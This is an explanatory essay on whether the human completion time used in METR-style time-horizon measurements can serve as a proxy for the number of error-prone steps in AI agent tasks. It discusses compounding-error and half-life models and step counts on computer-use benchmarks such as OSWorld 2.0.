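# Human completion time as a proxy for the number of steps in an AI agent's task

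## What do "human time" and "steps" mean for an agent's task?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. Researchers who test agents on software work usually measure the length of a task by its human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete it, regardless of how long the agent takes. People who argue about how reliable agents can become often use human time as if it counted the steps at which an agent can go wrong. Whether that is justified depends first on what "human time" and "steps" mean.

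Take a task called munge_data, one of the examples that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give for different lengths. The job is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format to another. Nobody supplies the conversion rules, so whoever does the task has to infer them from example files. Its human time is 56 minutes. An agent working on the same task leaves a log of its actions, which might look like this (the log is invented, for illustration):

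| Tool call | What the agent does | Choices that could sink the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files | None |
| 2 | Opens an example input file | None |
| 3 | Opens the matching output file | None |
| 4 | Writes a conversion script | Two: which rule to adopt where the examples fit more than one, and what to do with incomplete records |
| 5 | Runs the script on the examples | None |
| 6 | Compares the results with the examples and finds a date in the wrong format | None |
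| 7 | Corrects the date format | None |
| 8 | Runs the script again, and everything matches | None |
| 9 | Submits the script | One: whether to stop here or look for cases the examples leave out |

This task takes a human 56 minutes, and the log contains nine tool calls. The right-hand column gives the task's length as three, which can't be calculated from either the time or the number of tool calls.

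### Four things that people call a step

A tool call is one use of one tool, such as opening a file or running a program. The number of tool calls a task takes depends partly on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and runs the loop. The scaffold also determines what the log records as one action. If it let the agent open both example files with a single command, the log above would have eight rows, but the task would be no easier.

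A turn is one pass through the loop, in which the model writes something and the results come back. Some scaffolds let a model request several tools in the same turn, so calls 2 and 3 could happen in one turn. The number of turns can therefore differ from the number of tool calls, even within a single log.

A language model produces text one token at a time, and a token is often a word or part of a word. The script in call 4 might contain several hundred tokens. Most of them could have been different without harm, since a variable's name rarely matters as long as the script uses it consistently.

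An error-prone decision is a point in the task where a wrong choice can make the whole attempt fail. A single tool call may involve several such decisions or none. Not every mistake happens at such a point. The agent in the example got the date format wrong in call 4, but fixed it after the example files exposed the mistake. A wrong guess about incomplete records is more dangerous if none of those files contains an incomplete record, because the agent's own checks would not reveal the error.

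The word "step" is best kept for one logged action or tool call, with any other unit a study counts identified by name. The compounding argument, however, concerns error-prone decisions. Roughly, it supposes that a task contains $n$ such decisions, and that each has the same independent chance $\varepsilon$ of going wrong and causing the attempt to fail. The agent then succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At an error rate of 1%, a task with 100 decisions succeeds about 37% of the time. If the error rate is halved, the agent can handle 200 decisions with about the same success rate. A small fall in the error rate per decision therefore greatly increases the length of task an agent can finish, provided that "length" means $n$.

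Logs record tool calls, but they do not record $n$, because the danger in a choice depends on what would have happened had the agent chosen differently. To count the dangerous choices, someone would have to rerun the attempt from each point with another choice, or read the log and judge. Kwa and colleagues read and judged 63 failed runs by two older models, though they were sorting failures by type and not counting decisions. They attributed 16 of the 32 failures by OpenAI's o1 to giving up too early, which is a single bad decision, and everything before it in the log may have been fine. They attributed 12 of the 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 to repeating actions that had already failed. Such a run can add many tool calls while the agent stays stuck at the same point, so a log can be long because the agent faces many decisions or because it keeps getting the same one wrong.

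### How METR arrives at a human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced the human times used in Kwa and colleagues' paper. Most come from baseliners, people METR pays to do tasks while being timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running page of results and methods, describes baseliners as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and resources as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They start each task without prior context, which tends to make them slower than someone who already knows the project.

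METR then drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ times. If one baseliner takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the human time is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 75. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average.

Nearly all the tasks of a minute or more in the 2025 suite came from two collections, HCAST (software tasks of many kinds) and RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning). Kwa and colleagues used 558 baseline attempts from these, of which only 286 succeeded, so dropping the failures removes nearly half. The human time for a hard task is therefore the time taken by the people who completed it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) counts leaving out failed attempts among the sources of error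 in the measure.

Some human times are estimated or assigned rather than measured. If nobody attempted or finished a task, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes after asking an expert, according to METR's March note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). The 2025 suite had 21 tasks with estimated times. The RE-Bench tasks are all rated at eight hours, and an agent passes one by matching the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

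This procedure doesn't involve counting the baseliner's actions. A person who reads documentation for 50 minutes and types the answer in six gets the same 56 minutes as a person who makes a new choice every minute. Tasks with the same number of steps can also take different amounts of time. The shortest tasks in METR's suite are 66 "software atomic actions", such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Kwa and colleagues describe all of them as single-step tasks, yet their human times range from one to 30 seconds.

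### From human time to time horizon

The time horizon of an agent is the human time of tasks at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. To find it, METR runs each agent on each task several times (six or eight, depending on the round), scores every run as a success or a failure, and fits this curve separately for each agent:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

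Here $t$ is the task's human time, and $h$ and $\beta$ are the values that best fit the agent's record of successes and failures. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how fast the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The same formula is easier to read as $p = 1/(1+(t/h)^\beta)$. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon $h$ of one hour and a slope $\beta$ of 1. The curve predicts that it succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies slopes between roughly 0.8 and 1.

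Under the formula, each doubling of human time cuts the agent's odds of success by the same factor. Going from one minute to two therefore reduces the odds by the same factor as going from four hours to eight. A constant chance of failure per human minute would not produce this pattern. The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that the relation was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

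METR warns that a 50% horizon falls somewhere between two extremes, one where the agent has a 50% chance on every task of that length and one where the tasks split cleanly into those it can do and those it cannot. Its example is an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks with human times between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

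The formula has no term for what the agent does during a task, such as its tool calls, turns or decisions. Tokens come in only as a cap on the length of a run. Kwa and colleagues took the formula's general form from item response theory, a method in psychological testing that infers a question's difficulty from the record of who answers it correctly. They kept the curve but replaced the inferred difficulty with human time. Using human time in place of a number of steps is a further substitution, and the curve gives no support for it.

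### Where the measure came from and where it stands

The idea is older than METR's data. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with proposing human time as a measure of AI capabilities in 2023, and they find similar concepts in 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith on the computing power of the human brain and Ajeya Cotra on AI timelines. Ngo's version, "t-AGI", compares an artificial general intelligence with people who have a time $t$ to work on a task. A one-month AGI, for instance, outperforms most knowledgeable humans who get a month of working hours (167 hours) for the same task. To make this measurable, Kwa and colleagues considered only software and research tasks and used a 50% success rate. They also used the time people take instead of the time they are allowed, except on RE-Bench. Cotra, who has since joined METR, describes human time as METR's measure of "a task's difficulty" in *I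 underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

On the 2025 suite, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or about every five months when Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was attaching a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

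METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added tasks with much longer estimated human times and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, and the article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot. At that pace, a time horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 60 hours by late November. That figure is an extrapolation, and the confidence interval on the February figure already spans a factor of twelve.

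### A thousand one-hour problems

How METR defines a single task directly affects whether human time can stand in for a count of steps. METR treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. It also doesn't consider searching a text of ten million words for a few hidden facts a long task. Many people could split either job and work in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

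The compounding argument also applies to the maths problems. If an agent solves each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, and the task requires all 1,000 to be right, its chance of success is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Measured by the number of places where the attempt can fail, this is a very long task, but METR's rule gives its length as one hour, and the agent looks excellent at that length.

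The rule makes sense for METR's purpose, which is to find out how hard a piece of connected work an agent can complete. If separate problems could be added together, anyone could make a 1,000-hour task out of easy parts. But the rule means that METR designed human time to track difficulty and coherence, and deliberately excluded the number of separate problems. Within a single coherent task, the number of error-prone decisions may still grow with human time, perhaps in proportion to it, but the way METR defines and measures human time doesn't guarantee this.

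## How do human minutes enter the argument that reliability compounds?

The compounding argument begins with a count of error-prone decisions and has no minutes in it. With $n$ independent decisions and an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on each, an agent succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To find the longest task it can do at some success rate $s$, set that expression equal to $s$ and solve for $n$:

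$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln s}{\varepsilon}$$

For a 50% success rate, $-\ln s$ is about 0.69, so an agent's success rate falls to 50% at about 69 decisions if its error rate is 1%, and at about 138 if its error rate is 0.5%. The doubling is only approximate when errors are common. For example, cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% raises the number of decisions from 3.1 to 6.6.

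Sceptics and optimists both use this formula. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) sets out the sceptical version, in which $n$ is the number of tokens in a model's output, so a long output is almost sure to contain a fatal mistake. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in systems that check the model's output.

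Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) apply the formula in reverse in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To complete tasks of one, two, four, eight and 16 steps at a 50% success rate, a model needs an accuracy per step of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% respectively. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, yet each doubles the length of task the model can complete. Someone who tested only single steps would think that progress was slowing. The derivation assumes that accuracy is constant, that steps are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues offer it as an illustration and drop those assumptions in their experiments.

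How much an improvement seems to be worth also depends on what the user wants. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary software engineers. One has to check a coding agent's output every few human work hours and wants fewer errors between checks, so better agents can offer at most a 100% success rate. The other wants the longest task an agent can do at a tolerable error rate, and task length has no upper limit. Both engineers think in hours of human work, though, while the formula is in terms of decisions.

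### Replacing decisions with minutes

Logs don't record $n$, but human time is available for hundreds of tasks. The usual move is to assume that the number of decisions is proportional to human time $T$, so that $n = cT$, where $c$ is the number of error-prone decisions per human minute. The success rate becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{cT} \approx e^{-c\varepsilon T} = e^{-\lambda T}, \qquad \lambda = c\,\varepsilon$$

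The quantity $\lambda$ is a hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next human minute given no failure so far. Records of which tasks an agent passed or failed, with a human time for each, are enough to estimate $\lambda$ but not $c$ and $\varepsilon$ separately, since any pair with the same product gives the same curve.

The munge_data task takes a person 56 minutes, and its invented log contained three choices that could make the attempt fail, so $c$ is about 0.05 choices per minute. If each choice goes wrong 5% of the time, the agent succeeds on 86% of attempts. Under the formula, the same agent would succeed on 50% of attempts at tasks of this kind that take a person a little over four hours.

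People often substitute minutes for steps without writing down the conversion factor $c$. Sinha and colleagues derive their formula in steps, then apply it without a conversion factor to METR's chart of time horizons, which is in minutes. They are interested in how fast the horizon doubles, and a constant $c$ cancels out of any ratio between two horizons. It would not cancel if it changed from one model to the next.

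In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) motivate their formula with a long chain of reasoning that has a constant chance of an irrecoverable mistake per unit of work. This gives a success rate of $p^t$, where $t$ is the length of the task. They then explicitly use human time as $t$.

Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, argues that human time is a noisy estimate of how many challenging requirements a task contains, so time horizons are mostly not about time. Sourbut also treats the error rate as the share of possible subtasks that an agent can't yet do. If an agent can't do 1% of them, a task that draws 69 subtasks at random has about an even chance of including none of the missing ones. The average success rate is the same as if each error were an independent slip, but an agent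 that fails a task will tend to fail it again, so retrying helps much less.

### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord worked out the consequences of a constant risk per human minute. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrows the simplest model in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. With a constant hazard rate, the success rate decays exponentially with the length of the task, just as a radioactive sample decays with time:

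$$S(T) = e^{-\lambda T} = 2^{-T/T_{50}}, \qquad T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

$T_{50}$ is METR's 50% time horizon, and in this model it is the agent's half-life. It is measured in human time, so an agent with a half-life of one hour may finish or fail after running for only minutes. METR stressed in January 2026 that a time horizon measures the human labour an agent can replace, not how long it can work on its own.

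Under exponential decay, an agent's chance of failing on the next part of a task doesn't depend on how much it has already completed. If an agent with a half-life of one hour has got through the first three hours of a four-hour task without a fatal error, its chance of finishing is 50%, the same as for a new one-hour task. Ord notes that this would be surprising for something that reasons, since one might expect earlier progress to make the rest easier or more confusing.

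It also follows that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds at 90% of 30-minute tasks should manage 81% of one-hour tasks and 66% of two-hour tasks. Ord uses the rule to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply repeat that to produce two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

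The same formula converts a horizon at one success rate into a horizon at any other. The horizon at success rate $p$ is $\ln p / \ln q$ times the horizon at success rate $q$, which gives these predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length if the 50% horizon is 12 hours | Ord's estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.9 hours | 1 year |
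| 90% | about 1/7 | 1.8 hours | 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 10 minutes | 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1 minute | 6 years |

The last column shows roughly how long the stricter horizon would take to reach a given length after the 50% horizon does, if horizons double every seven months. Faster progress would shorten these delays: the 99% horizon lags by about six doublings, which would take only two years if horizons doubled every four months.

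Ord tested the constant-hazard model informally by drawing exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. The curves fitted some agents better than METR's own curves and others worse. Overall they did about as well, with one adjustable number per agent instead of METR's two. The 80% horizon is a sharper test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the constant-hazard model predicts a factor of only 3.1.

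Ord never claimed that the hazard was exactly constant, and has since concluded that it falls as a task goes on. However, Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that time-horizon curves can't establish that it falls.

The model also explains why horizons at different success rates would grow at the same pace. If the hazard is constant, halving it doubles the horizon at every success rate, and METR found that 50% and 80% horizons both doubled about every seven months. Ord takes this as a sign that the hazard has been halving every seven months. The web version of the essay extends the rule to hazards that change during a task, but the rule fails there. For example, if the accumulated risk grew with the square root of a task's length, halving the hazard would quadruple every horizon. Even a constant hazard is the product $c\varepsilon$, so it would also halve if agents found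 ways to do the same task with half as many risky decisions, without getting better at any one of them.

### Why it doesn't matter how anyone cuts up a task

The constant hazard model gives the same answer however anyone divides the task. This is Ord's best defence against the obvious objection that the number of steps depends on how someone counts them.

Take an agent with a half-life of 60 minutes. Viewed whole, a 60-minute task gives it a 50% chance. Viewed as six 10-minute tasks, it gives the agent an 89% chance on each, and 0.89 multiplied by itself six times is again about 50%. Ord also divides the hour into a 20-minute task and forty one-minute tasks. The agent has a 79% chance on the first and 98.9% on each of the others, which once more multiplies out to 50%. In general, the model requires that

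$$S(a+b) = S(a)\,S(b)$$

for any two stretches of human time $a$ and $b$. Exponential decay is the only steadily falling curve with this property. A model that requires it therefore has to be exponential, and it never has to mention how many pieces a task has.

The same thing happens with the munge_data log. Three risky decisions, each with a 5% chance of error, give a success rate of 86%. If we count all nine tool calls instead, the average error rate per call must be 1.7% to give the same 86%. There are three times as many steps, each with about a third of the error rate on average, so the hazard per human minute is the same.

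As long as $c$ is fixed, one agent's success can be predicted from human time without knowing $c$. The model assumes that risk is proportional to human time, so it doesn't need a count of steps. This assumption is substantial because it implies that ten minutes a person would spend reading documentation carry as much risk for the agent as ten minutes spent choosing between designs. Individual tasks can depart from this pattern, but the differences have to average out over tasks of the same length.

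Holmes and Schmitt's results show that an exponential curve reveals little about steps. They used 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs, and defined each problem's human time as the average time of its five fastest human solvers. For each of 22 model configurations, they sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted an exponential curve to the groups' success rates. The median $R^2$, a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was 0.92. For the best-covered configuration, GPT-5.4 at a high effort setting, $R^2$ was 0.994 and the half-life was about four hours.

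These fits are tentative because each curve rests on at most six points, Holmes and Schmitt had to leave out groups in which a model solved nothing, and the half-life for GPT-5.4 ranged from 3.8 to five hours depending on the number of groups. Even if the fits are right, a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical idea, after which there isn't much left to get wrong. Holmes and Schmitt say themselves that these problems are a poor place to look for a long chain of comparable steps. If success decays exponentially even on these problems, exponential decay can't be good evidence that such a chain exists, though Ord had suggested that it was indirect evidence of one.

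Independence turns out to matter less than the textbook derivation suggests. In the talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Cozmin Ududec starts from the chain rule of probability, by which the chance of doing every step well enough is the product of each step's chance given success on the steps before it. This holds however much the steps depend on one another. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

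$$P(\text{success}) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of getting step $i$ right after getting all the earlier ones right, and $-\ln p_i$ is its surprisal. A constant hazard only requires the total surprisal to grow in proportion to human time. Ududec acknowledges leaving "step" vague, but this matters less than it may seem because the total is the same however finely one divides the task.

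### What still has to be true

The model needs more support when someone uses it to compare short tasks with long ones, one kind of work with another, or this year's agents with last year's. It also needs more support when someone turns a half-life back into an error rate per step. These uses rest on assumptions that need testing:

- Short and long tasks contain the same number of error-prone decisions per human minute. If long tasks involve more repetition, for instance, $n$ grows more slowly than $T$. Were it to grow with the square root of human time, the 99% horizon would be about 1/4,800 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/70.
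- Different kinds of task contain the same number of decisions per human minute. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a step consists of looking up a number and adding it to a running total. If that takes a person five seconds, the task has 12 decisions per minute, over 200 times as many as munge_data. The hazard could still be the same if each addition were correspondingly safer, but there is no reason to expect it.
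- Different agents, and agents from different years, face the same number of decisions per human minute. Otherwise a longer half-life could mean fewer decisions and not better ones.
- Every decision is equally risky.
- Agents don't repair their errors. Ord's reading of the good fit was that current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

All of these assume that a task with a human time of $t$ minutes behaves like the first $t$ minutes of a longer one, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. METR's data can't show whether this is true, because each task in the suite has only one length. When an agent does worse on four-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks, the reason may be that it has more chances to fail, or that problems that take people four hours are usually harder.

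Differences between tasks can also make a constant hazard appear to fall, as Ord points out in a footnote. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and two hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 48% at one hour and 13% at four hours. A single constant hazard that gave 48% at one hour would give only 5% at four hours. The overall results would therefore suggest that the risk falls as a task goes on, even though it is constant in every task.

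Equal risk is a strong assumption, because the number of decisions can be proportional to human time without reliability compounding. Jacob Hilton shows this in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, which treats a long task as one that is more likely to contain a very hard part. In Hilton's model, each subtask has a random difficulty, and the agent succeeds if its ability, also drawn at random, exceeds the difficulty of the hardest subtask. If the number of subtasks is proportional to human time, the model produces METR's curve with a slope $\beta$ of 1. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would then succeed at 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, compared with 25% and 6% in Ord's model.

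Hilton found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models in METR's data. Most were a little below 1, as one would expect if human time were a noisy measure of the number of subtasks, since noise flattens the curve. Hilton grants that an agent can fail on something easier than the hardest subtask, and thinks the ideal model would let long tasks have both more subtasks and harder ones. In reply, Ord called the constant hazard a first-order approximation and a null hypothesis, and expected another model to beat it eventually. Ord would also find it more natural to assume that an agent has to pass a series of subtasks with unequal risks.

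Where researchers do know the number of steps, multiplying per-step success rates can give badly wrong forecasts. *h1* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason over longer horizons, chains together school maths problems. Before that training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved 35.1% and 20.1%. The predicted rate for three problems was nearly three times the actual rate. The model was not an agent with tools, so the size of the gap may not carry over to agents.

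### Two agents with the same half-life

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, each have a half-life of one hour. Agent A faces one error-prone decision every ten human minutes and gets about one in nine wrong. Agent B faces ten such decisions every human minute and gets about one in 870 wrong.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a one-hour task | 6 | 600 |
| Error rate per decision | 10.9% | 0.12% |
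| Success rate on one-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate on two-hour tasks | 25% | 25% |
| Success rate on one-hour tasks if clearer instructions remove one average decision | 56% | 50% |
| Half-life if the error rate falls to 0.1% | 115 hours | 69 minutes |

METR's procedure would give these two agents the same time horizon, and Ord's model would predict the same success rates for both at every task length. The agents are therefore equivalent for anyone who only wants to know whether to hand over a two-hour task.

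The difference matters a lot to anyone trying to improve these agents. Clearer instructions that settle one decision in advance noticeably help agent A but do almost nothing for agent B, which still has 599 other decisions to get right.

The difference is even larger for a forecaster. Suppose the forecaster believes that no agent will get its error rate per decision below 0.1%. Agent B is nearly there, so its half-life can grow by only another nine minutes unless it makes fewer decisions. Agent A could reach a half-life of 115 hours, nearly three working weeks. The forecaster needs to know which kind of agent they are looking at, but success rates plotted against human time would look identical for both.

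## Do agents take more steps on tasks that take people longer?

Agents appear to take more steps on tasks that take people longer, but the number of steps grows much more slowly than human time. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from computer use, in which an agent looks at screenshots and operates a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. Researchers count steps, but nobody has counted the error-prone decisions that would distinguish agent A from agent B. If steps grew in proportion to human time, it would be more plausible that those decisions did too.

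### A benchmark with human times and step counts

*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It is a benchmark of 108 computer-use tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim by following the company's guidelines, finding receipts in an inbox, matching them to bank charges and recovering employee details from an earlier report. A new email can change the requirements while the agent works. Each run lasts at most 500 steps, where a step is one turn and can contain several tool calls.

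The human times are rougher than METR's. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes or two to five hours, and Yuan and colleagues took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. They count a task as easy for people if it takes less than 30 minutes and hard if it takes more than two hours. Agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones. Tasks that took 301 to 450 steps made up 18.9% of the easy tasks and 42.9% of the hard ones.

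Agents take more steps on tasks that take people longer. But nearly 80% of the easy tasks took more than 150 steps. If steps grew in proportion to human time, a task that takes people four times as long as one of those would take more than 600 steps, which can't be observed because agents were capped at 500.

Yuan and colleagues also found that human time tracks agents' effort more closely than their outcomes. They rated a task as hard for agents if five models averaged less than 0.3 of the available points, and as easy if they averaged more than 0.7. Of the tasks that are hard for people, 76.3% were hard for agents. Of the tasks that are easy for people, 44.4% were hard for agents and only 11.1% were easy. Some quick tasks require things that agents do badly, such as checking by eye that an edited video looks right, or closing a pop-up that moves between the screenshot and the click. Yuan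 and colleagues conclude that time-horizon trends from software tasks apply only partly to computer use.

I would not lean on the 44.4% very hard, were this an informal note; put formally, it rests on very few tasks.

The percentages fit only a split of the 108 tasks into nine that are easy for people, 61 medium and 38 hard, so 44.4% is four tasks out of nine. The shares for steps are not multiples of a ninth, so they must come from a different grouping, and their direction is more reliable than their exact values. The rate of full completion does fall as tasks take people longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the 25 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes and none of the 17 that take more than 163 minutes.

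The difficulty ratings also go out of date quickly. The best agent in June earned 54.8% of the points. By September, *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had measured 76.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 52 selected OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

### Steps grow more slowly than human time

The original OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks, provides a second point for comparison. Its median human time is about two minutes, and agents take about 30 steps per task. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes people about 48 times as long, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps, which is only 10.6 times as many. If steps grow as human time to the power $\alpha$, then

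$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(318/30)}{\ln 48} \approx \frac{2.36}{3.87} \approx 0.6$$

With a power of 0.6, doubling the human time multiplies the number of steps by about 1.5. Steps per human minute fall from about 15 on the short tasks to a little over three on the long ones.

This estimate is weakened by the fact that the 30 steps and the 318 steps may come from different agents. Aggarwal and colleagues ran 21 agent configurations on both benchmarks and counted individual actions, such as a click or a typed string. The table shows six of these configurations. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. The last column assumes the same 48-fold increase in human time.

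| Agent | Actions per OSWorld task | Actions per OSWorld 2.0 task | Increase | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V Turbo (reasoning on) | 19.2 | 92 | 4.8-fold | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | 19.8 | 149 | 7.5-fold | 0.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra-high effort) | 19.9 | 194 | 9.8-fold | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low effort) | 20.0 | 201 | 10-fold | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (low effort) | 29.5 | 379 | 12.8-fold | 0.66 |
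| Claude Opus 5 (low effort) | 23.8 | 316 | 13.3-fold | 0.67 |

Claude Opus 5 had the largest increase of all 21 configurations, but that increase is still far below 48-fold. The results for tokens are similar. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra at high effort generated 8.9 times as many tokens per task, a power of 0.56, and Claude Opus 5 generated 17 times as many, a power of 0.73.

These powers are rough, mainly because the two benchmarks contain different kinds of work. OSWorld 2.0 has far more tasks that span several applications, and it includes video editing and engineering design. This could account for part of the difference in steps per minute. The 48-fold figure also compares medians, while the step counts are means, which a few very long runs can raise considerably. Aggarwal and colleagues used only 50 tasks from the first benchmark and 52 from the second, and they selected them to preserve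 the agents' scores, not the spread of human times.

The 500-step cap makes the power look lower than it is. Claude Opus 4.7 hit its step or time budget in 26 of its 108 runs, and some of those would have continued much longer. Even without the cap, though, steps probably wouldn't be proportional to human time. For the power to be 1, Opus 4.7 would have to average 1,440 steps per task. If all 26 of those runs stopped at exactly 500 steps, they would have had to average about 5,000 instead to bring the overall average that high.

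Failed runs may bias the estimate in the other direction. Opus 4.7 fully completed only 13.9% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, so most of its 318 steps per task come from runs that didn't fully succeed. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that three web agents took nearly twice as many steps on tasks they failed as on tasks they completed. If successful runs took half of 318 steps, the power would be 0.43. But failure doesn't always lengthen a run. On 13 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues selected because GPT-6 Astra completed them at every effort setting, the model took 171 actions at high effort, compared with 149 across all the tasks.

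*UI-CUBE* (2025), a separate benchmark of office software, compares agents' steps with people's steps instead of their time. The agents' step counts again grew more slowly than the human measure. People need 5.6 steps on the simple tasks and 41.4 on the complex ones, a 7.4-fold increase. Claude Computer Use 4.0 took 3.3 times as many steps as people on the simple tasks but only 2.1 times as many on the complex ones, so its count rose 4.7-fold. The ratios for an OpenAI model, 1.9 and 1.2, also imply a 4.7-fold increase.

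### The count depends on the scaffold

All of these numbers depend on what the scaffold records as a step. Yuan and colleagues ran two Claude models on the same 108 tasks, both with a limit of one tool call per step and with several calls allowed per step, while GPT-5.5 always puts several calls in a step.

| Agent | Calls allowed per step | Tool calls per task | Steps per task | Tasks fully completed |
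|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 190.5 | 190.5 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 481.8 | 103 | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 318.4 | 318.4 | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 597.1 | 160.7 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 149.8 | 95.2 | 13.0% |

Batching cut Opus 4.8's steps from about 190 to 103, while its tool calls rose to 482. Whether batching made the work shorter or longer depends on whether we count steps or tool calls. The choice of agent matters as much, since Opus 4.7 made four times as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 when both could batch.

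Comparing the figure of 30 steps for the original OSWorld with the OSWorld 2.0 figures in this table can give a power anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, depending on which OSWorld 2.0 figure is used. Those comparisons would mix units, so the runs with the same agent and the same unit on both benchmarks are better evidence.

Aggarwal and colleagues isolated the effect of batching more cleanly by running GPT-6 Astra on the same 50 OSWorld tasks, first with its usual batches and then with only one action allowed per screenshot. It scored 91.6% both times, but took 7.1 steps per task with batches and 16.5 without them. An estimate of its error rate per step would therefore differ by a factor of more than two between the runs, solely because of how the steps were logged.

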